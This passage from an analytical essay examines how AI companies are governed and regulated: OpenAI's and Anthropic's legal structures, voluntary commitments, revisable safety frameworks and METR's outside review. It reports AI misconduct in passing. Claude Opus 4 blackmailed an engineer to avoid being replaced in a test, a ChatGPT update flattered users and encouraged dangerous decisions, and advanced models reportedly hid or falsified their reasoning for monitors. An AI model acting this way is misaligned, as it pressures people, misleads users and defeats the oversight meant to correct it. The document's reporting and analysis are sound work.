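Strine thinks corporations undermine regulation mainly with money. They can spend more than ordinary people because they use their investors' money, though most of those investors never agreed to spend it on politics. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not limit what corporations spend on their own political messages. Strine argues that most of the spending since then has aimed to weaken regulation, and complains that companies boast of climate targets while paying to block climate laws.

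Besides the shareholder vote and the ban on gifts to partisan committees, he would make directors confirm that anyone who receives the company's money holds views consistent with its stated ethical values. That rule looks easy to evade, because a company can write its values so vaguely that almost any politician shares them.

The ban faces a serious constitutional obstacle. Federal law has barred corporations from giving directly to federal candidates since 1907, and the courts accept this. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that people may give unlimited amounts to groups that spend independently of candidates, and companies now do so too. Courts would probably strike down a ban that covered those groups unless the Supreme Court changed its position.

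The shareholder vote has a better chance. In *Citizens United*, the court said that shareholders who disliked a company's spending could object through "corporate democracy", and the vote Strine proposes would give them a practical way to do so. Opponents would reply that requiring a supermajority for speech singles speech out, since a company doesn't need one to build a factory. Britain has required companies to get shareholders' approval for political donations since 2001, though only by a simple majority, and companies there have been able to operate under that rule.

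A shareholder vote would do little at some of the most important companies. Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, so he would need few allies to reach two-thirds. Wealthy executives could also spend their own money, as Musk has done on a huge scale. And companies would keep lobbying to influence the details of bills.

The cigarette law raises a more basic doubt about whether limits on corporate election spending would work. In 1965 federal law already banned corporations from spending on federal elections, which is stricter than anything Strine proposes. The tobacco companies still won, with the help of skilled lobbyists and powerful members of Congress from tobacco-growing states. Limits may still be worth having now that AI companies and their investors have begun paying for election campaigns, but they would not have prevented the best-known case of the problem they are meant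 to solve.

### Is anything urgent?

Strine concludes that "rapid, careless" development of AI will not fix any urgent problem, and that AI offers no answer to climate change, poverty or war. He does allow that AI developed with care could help with such problems over time. If he is right, little would be lost by waiting, and that would settle much of this argument.

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a large final-stage trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat pulmonary fibrosis. This scarring of the lungs often kills within five years of diagnosis. People with the disease might see the drug's development as urgent because, if it works, more patients will die with each year of delay.

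However, the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years even if all goes well. Most of that time is spent testing whether the drug helps patients, and releasing a more powerful chatbot three months earlier would not shorten that testing. The company could not safely skip the trial either, since many drugs that look promising at this stage fail. In rentosertib's case, Strine is wrong that nothing is urgent, but he is right that carelessness would not help.

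His phrase also joins two things that can occur separately. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year to develop because governments paid for factories before the results were in and companies overlapped steps they usually take in turn. The companies still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the accelerated approvals of 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The swine flu programme of 1976 was also fast, but officials continued it after small studies suggested that the virus was mild.

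Utah is trying to be both quick and careful with AI in a pilot program. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that software from Nolla Health is allowed to prescribe a short list of acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it is issued, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample. Patients get the service now, and a mistake with an acne cream is unlikely to do serious harm.

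The hard case is a general model that could speed up medical research but could also help someone cause a catastrophe. Suppose such a model would save 10,000 lives a year, and a regulator holds it back for 90 days of testing. About 2,500 people would die because of the delay. The testing is still worthwhile if it takes more than a quarter of a percentage point off the chance of an accident that would kill a million people. If the model would save 100,000 lives a year, the testing has to reduce that chance by about two and a half points. Nobody knows well how many lives a model would save or how much testing would reduce the risk, but the deaths from delay grow with its length, so a few months of testing for the most powerful models is much easier to defend than the years of delay that Peltzman and Wardell complained about.

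## Corporate forms compared, from foundation-owned firms to OpenAI and Anthropic

A company can also hold a model back for testing without a regulator's order, provided the people who control the company want to. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual legal structures meant to put such people in charge. Some European companies have had similar structures for more than a century, so there is some evidence on whether changing who controls a company changes what it does.

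### Companies owned by foundations

The Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to pay for scientific research, and left it his brewery when he died. The foundation now owns less than a third of Carlsberg's shares, but those shares carry about three-quarters of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk in much the same way. Nobody owns the foundations, so no heir or investor can press them to sell. The United States has few such companies because a 1969 tax law generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20% of a business.

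*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by the economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues, compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other owners. Foundations kept their shares longer, replaced managers less often and borrowed less, and their companies survived longer. According to an often-quoted figure from this research, foundation-owned companies have a 60% chance of lasting 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange were no less profitable than the rest, which is surprising because nobody at a foundation gets rich when profits rise.

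The survival figure probably makes foundation ownership look better than it is. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the comparison group includes many weak young companies that no founder would have given away. Foundations can also be impatient. In 2025, Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive after it had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs and its share price had fallen steeply. A few months later, its foundation pushed out most of the independent directors because it wanted faster change.

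The bigger limitation is that these studies measure how well a company does for itself. They cover profit, debt, survival and sometimes the treatment of staff, but not pollution, injuries or deceived customers. A company could do well on everything they measure while harming the public as DuPont did.

Individual cases suggest that foundation ownership doesn't reliably stop a company from harming others. Novo Nordisk raised the American list price of insulin for years alongside Eli Lilly and Sanofi, and all three announced large cuts in 2023 under the same political pressure. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch, the German engineering company that supplied the engine software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. In 2019 Bosch paid German prosecutors €90 million for failing to supervise its staff properly. Foundation-owned companies may still do less harm on average, but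 nobody has shown that they do.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to the Associated Press the difference this form can make (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). He said Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. A public benefit charter would have let them weigh that concern against the price.

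But letting directors protect the public doesn't make them do it. Suppose a board releases a product that it expects will earn $10 billion and do $12 billion of damage to outsiders. If the directors have no conflict of interest and considered both figures in good faith, a court will probably let the decision stand. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, not the people harmed, and shareholders in a listed company must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

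Shareholders seldom have reason to sue a company for being too profitable. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports very little public litigation against directors over a company's stated purpose. It also notes that the form may be nearly redundant, because courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide freedom to consider people other than shareholders.

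The law professor Haskell Murray checked early benefit corporations in states that required them to publish a report on their public benefit, and found that fewer than one in ten had done so. Delaware requires only a report to shareholders every two years, with no outside audit. A public benefit charter therefore helps directors who already want to be careful but does little to restrain the others.

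### OpenAI, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It soon needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Any returns above that cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's board controlled the whole group and had no duty to make a profit for anyone.

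On November 17, 2023, that board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody challenged its right to do so in court. But nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

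The directors had the legal power, but OpenAI could not exist without Microsoft and its own employees. Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. The employees were about to sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital, and those shares might have become worthless if OpenAI had collapsed. The sale went through in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly triple the $29 billion of a year earlier.

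This is good evidence that a board can't govern a company whose staff will all walk out, but weaker evidence that profit defeated safety. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The directors also explained their decision badly, and some employees may simply have thought it was a mistake. A board that could publicly state a clear safety reason might have kept the support of more of the staff.

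### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's investors used contracts to press it to restructure. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for the money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit with a valuable stake but little control over the business. A $40 billion round led by SoftBank in March 2025 could shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of that year.

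The attorneys general of Delaware and California then had to decide whether to object. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and they could have sued to keep the nonprofit's assets working for its mission. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring went ahead in October. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, the limit on investors' profits disappeared, and the renamed OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the shares. The two attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that included the following:

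- The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company.
- On matters of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

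The second condition is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which would let directors trade some safety for profit. The conditions can also be enforced by a public official who owns no OpenAI shares and can't be hired away by Microsoft. This was the only time in OpenAI's history that someone with legal power and no financial stake made the company change an important plan.

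Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the agreement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation also has money at stake. Its 26% of OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, when investors valued the company at about $500 billion. If the foundation's committee stops an important release, the foundation will have less to spend on charitable work.

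Thomsen and the law professor Henry Hansmann found that Danish foundation-owned companies did better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's managers, for example by having different members. OpenAI has moved slightly toward this separation. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

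Musk, who had helped fund the original nonprofit and now owned a rival AI company, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the founding mission. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it that October. The lawsuit has not undone it, and Altman was still running the company in November 2026. Normally only a nonprofit's own directors and the attorney general can enforce its purpose. This is usually sensible because it prevents competitors from suing over a charity's mission to harm it, but in OpenAI's case it means the public depends on two state attorneys general who have many other duties.

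### Who controls Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has been a public benefit corporation from the start. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the company gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. It has five kinds of share:

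| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and earlier investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
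| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The trust is meant to have five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. In October 2026 the four in office were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That is fair, since none of the four made a career in AI, though a trustee's main job is to choose good directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy.

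The founders' power is newer. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that, shortly before the offering, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve it. The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast those votes, so any four can outvote all the other shareholders, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes follow the public's vote.

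The trust formally elects a majority of the board, four directors to the founders' three, but its control over one of those four seats is limited. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove that seat's director without alleging misconduct. The employees then vote on the question. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on the nominating committee. The director in that seat and the three elected by the founders would together have four of the seven votes. Mowshowitz therefore concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. At OpenAI, an alliance between the chief executive and the staff defeated the board.

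The trust can also lose its majority when seats are vacant. In October 2026, one of its board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the charter in force that month let the chief executive break a tie.

### Who can change the terms or enforce them

Under the same charter, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, however, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The company wanted this as a way out if the experiment went wrong. Outside investors now need the founders' votes to form a majority on general shareholder matters.

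The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer can't replace everyone at once.

A trust normally has beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for neglecting them. Anthropic's trust is intended to benefit humanity, which can't sue. The trust agreement instead gives that right to the trustees, the company, the founders' company and large shareholders. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders qualify only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep holding them throughout the lawsuit. At the offering's valuation of about $1.5 trillion,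 a 10% stake would cost $75 billion even if half of Anthropic's value lay in shares that don't count toward the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would not fix the main problem. *Amoral Drift* argues that shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably not trustees who let it do something dangerous and profitable. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, since an attorney general can enforce it. Anthropic's advantage is that its trustees, unlike OpenAI's foundation, own no large block of shares in the company they oversee. Combining the two would be better than either, because the trustees would have nothing to gain and a public official could act if they neglected their duties.

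### What Anthropic told investors

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. It had warned buyers that AI might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, and that their votes would generally make no difference. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has promised to give away 80% of them (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the offer price each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so a founder who keeps that promise would still have about $4 billion that rises and falls with the share price.

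Buyers readily accepted weak votes, perhaps because weak votes have not hurt them before. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of voting share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Like the Danish studies, these figures measure only returns to shareholders.

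The pressure from suppliers and lenders is harder to see in a table of votes. By early November Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, so the company has to keep growing very fast to meet its commitments. Google, which has no vote through its Class N shares, can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A director who wants to delay a model will therefore have to take Google into account.

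Anthropic could afford a short delay, however. Mowshowitz puts its cash on hand at $131 billion before the offering. The company would keep selling its older models while it tested a new one, so a 90-day delay would cost much less than a quarter's revenue. Falling a year behind its competitors would be harder to withstand, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

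### Google's simpler arrangement

Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes, about the same share as Anthropic's founders, but Page and Brin don't share power with a trust. Google's 2004 IPO prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which had no legal force.

The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would have given them more independence in deciding how Google used their most powerful systems. Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind's parent company can still overrule its leaders on safety.

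Founder control at Google and Anthropic can let the founders override investors, whether those investors want to force a reckless release or stop one. Anthropic's trust adds a check on the founders, but it matters only if the trustees disagree with them.

### Amoral drift

Luigi Zingales, who studied DuPont's decision with Shapira, and Oliver Hart use the term "amoral drift" for the way companies lose their social commitments under market pressure. Suppose shares in a clean company are worth $100. A bidder offers $105 and plans to raise profits by polluting, which will do $30 of harm to others per share. One shareholder would give up 50 cents to spare others a dollar of harm. If that shareholder could decide alone, they would count the harm as a $15 loss and turn down the extra $5. But in a company with many shareholders, their chance of deciding the outcome might be only one in a thousand.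 The harm then counts as a loss of 1.5 cents, so they sell, and so does everyone else. Directors who understand this may have the company pollute first, to keep the share price high and the bidder away.

Founder control solves that problem, because a bidder can't take over Anthropic if the founders refuse to sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have defended themselves against the wrong people. Staff and suppliers who hold shares, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", want profit as much as ordinary investors do, and unlike those investors, they can shut the company down by leaving. Start-ups create superstakeholders by paying in shares when they can't afford to pay enough in cash.

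The account fits what happened at OpenAI, but it partly rests on guesses about motives, as acknowledged in the chapter. Employees can also push for more caution. A group of OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic, and a laboratory known for recklessness might lose researchers it could not replace. Whether employees push for caution will depend on what they believe about the danger as well as on what their shares are worth.

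A few weeks after Altman's return, Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, raised a broader objection in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He argued that companies will find it hard to restrain the profit motive when so much money is at stake, even with inventive structures. Freeing directors from shareholders also doesn't ensure that they know what is good for society or will pursue it. Anthropic's structure is open to this objection because its trustees answer mainly to one another. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

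OpenAI defends its structure by saying that donations and capped profits could never have paid for the computers it needs, and that its foundation grows richer as the business succeeds. This is a good defence of raising money, but it makes the foundation's finances depend on the business it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic defends its own structure by calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and describing the trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to that mission. Its more modest description from 2023, that the trust was an experiment and not yet a model for others to copy, is still the most accurate.

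*Amoral Drift* considers some remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it had accidents. But safety is hard to measure, even for an aircraft maker, and a danger might take longer than three years to appear. A company could also borrow from investors who accept low interest as long as it keeps its mission. If the founders abandoned the mission, the debt would turn into shares and dilute everyone else's, which is a clever way to make drift expensive for the people who cause it. But few lenders would accept low interest on the hundreds of billions of dollars that a frontier developer needs. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

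### What would count as a test

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Much of what these companies do for the public is not a test of that kind. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit. That could do a great deal of good, but a tobacco company could make the same gift without selling fewer cigarettes. A chief executive's decision to delay a product isn't much of a test either, since a sensible executive at an ordinary company would also delay a product that might embarrass the company.

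A convincing test of these structures would need a finished model that customers were waiting for, a rival about to release something similar, and a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. Anthropic's trustees or the directors they appoint, or OpenAI's safety committee, would have to block the release and keep to that decision over the following weeks, as the share price fell and employees worked out what they had lost. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, though not over a model release, and reversed the decision within days.

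Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and another company official normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. But if they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' systems already create the same danger, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. Companies in a race will be very tempted to use that argument, so the trust's refusal to approve such a report would be strong evidence that it is independent.

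The public might never hear about an objection, however. Aprill says it is hard to know how well an AI company is governed because it doesn't have to publish much, and a trustee who objected in private could be persuaded to back down or replaced at the end of a term. Lawmakers could require developers to tell a regulator whenever a director, trustee or safety committee objects to a release, and what the company did next. Such a rule would cost almost nothing and make it much harder for companies to override objectors quietly.

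## What AI developers have done so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so companies have been selling AI like it to the public for only four years. DuPont had been using PFOA for about ten years before it found the first signs of harm. Even so, AI developers have already made safety promises, issued warnings, faced lawsuits and paid for election campaigns, as the older industries did.

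### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more signed over the following year. Their promises included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

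In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for every yes. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

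These scores probably understate how many promises the companies kept, because a company got no point for a promise it said nothing about. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The 53% is best read as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since many already tested their models before signing.

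The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. By contrast, the companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than average. But large AI companies also publish more, which may explain part of their lead.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI until people can control it, gave a harsher assessment. In December 2025, the highest overall grade its expert panel gave any developer was C+, and the highest grade for plans to control AI smarter than people was D. The grades for control plans depend on how dangerous the panel thinks such AI would be, so someone who doubts that danger could reasonably ignore them.

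Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after signing, companies publish an account of what they did about each commitment. On that schedule, the companies that signed the September 2026 commitment would report in March 2027. Their reports would be a simple first test of whether companies keep the new promises better than they kept the old ones.

### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

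A developer's own safety framework is usually more specific than its promises to the White House, but the developer can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It said it would announce any such change and still protect the public better than the rival.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on. The new policy instead required Anthropic to publish regular risk reports. By the time it published the second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August, the company had changed the policy again, including the thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that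 helps create new biological weapons.

Some rewriting is healthy, since nobody had measured most of these dangers in 2023, and engineers also revised boiler standards as they learned why boilers burst. Outsiders have also learned a good deal from the risk reports that they would not otherwise know. But both companies now make their caution depend partly on what rivals do, as Strine's soccer analogy and the economic models of races predict. A company that sets its own limit can also move it when it starts to restrict what the company does, as happened with DuPont's limit for PFOA in drinking water.

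### Bad news that companies published

AI developers have often published the kind of bad news that cigarette companies hid. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a test in which the model received information that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model tried to blackmail the engineer. No law required Anthropic to run the test or publish the result.

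According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

Other developers have been less forthcoming. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the safety documentation until weeks later, which led 60 British politicians to accuse it of breaking an international commitment. Publishing a worrying test result is also easier than acting on it. Anthropic began selling Claude Opus 4 on the same day it published the blackmail results, and the extra safeguards it added were for a different danger, that the model might help people make weapons.

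### What METR found at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic showed internal data to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and let it interview staff. Outsiders usually get less access to a frontier developer. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

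METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains how uncertain this is:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Judgment of most of METR's team | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
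| Trend in benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same trend, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The benchmark figures alone can't rule out a small speed-up. METR had better evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the most important point.

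METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup at just under a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Brinsa notes that Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

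The public statement was probably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would have wanted to know how close the figure was, because the company's policy attached consequences to crossing a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the company appeared to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

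On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones.

This resembles the weakness in the 1976 chemicals law more than the tobacco companies' lies. The company decided for itself which side of the line it was on, and put the doubt in a document the public couldn't read. The large difference is that Anthropic showed that document to a critic, which DuPont would never have done. Anthropic also let critical reviews appear when it could have stopped them. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in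 Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions in November made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other laboratories. That may be a good safety argument as well as a commercial one, because faster rivals would make a race worse. It is a weaker reason to refuse lawmakers who offer to keep the evidence secret. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined. He asked again for a confidential copy in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), and gave the company a week.

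Anthropic's trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not. METR's review happened because the company's managers agreed to it.

### What employees have warned about

In 2023 OpenAI promised its team researching how to control very advanced AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led that research, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Liability* (2026), the former federal technologist Erie Meyer says OpenAI's former chief technology officer later told The New Yorker that the promise of computing power had never been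 realistic.

That same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company dropped the terms. DuPont's employees had kept quiet because they needed their pay. OpenAI's had a much stronger reason to do so, because their shares were sometimes worth millions of dollars.

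OpenAI's April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT is a clearer case of commercial pressure. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The updated model flattered people excessively and sometimes encouraged dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew it in less than a week and published an account of the mistake, acknowledging that it had overruled its testers. Meyer complains that the company announced this on a blog instead of telling the people who had received bad advice. Still, OpenAI acted much faster than DuPont, which waited decades. Withdrawing software is cheap and the old version was ready to use, so this shows how OpenAI behaves when acting responsibly costs little.

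In 2025, OpenAI employees saw messages about violence from a ChatGPT user, and some wanted to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police because it decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat. The user opened another account, and in February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town.

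Meyer asks whether keeping quiet was a business decision. It may have been, but reporting users also does harm. If one user in 10,000 writes something violent enough to worry a reviewer, a company with a billion users might report 100,000 people to the police, nearly all of them harmless. OpenAI's apology doesn't settle whether the judgment was careless or only unlucky. A court would need to see what the employees wrote and who overruled them, and OpenAI has not published those discussions.

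The most recent warnings concern unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports what more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios. They said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, and that some want the companies to stop training new ones. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees told Axios that they fear executives will choose profit over safety.

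OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Worried staff are also more likely to contact a reporter. But the sources have direct knowledge of models that outsiders can't test, and comparable worries inside the cigarette companies took years to become public. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused the breach at Hugging Face, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have come too late to prevent it.

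### Lawsuits over chatbots and social media

The first important American case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms.

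A settlement gives the families money sooner and with certainty, but it is less useful to everyone else because no appeals court decides what the law is and the companies' internal documents may stay private.

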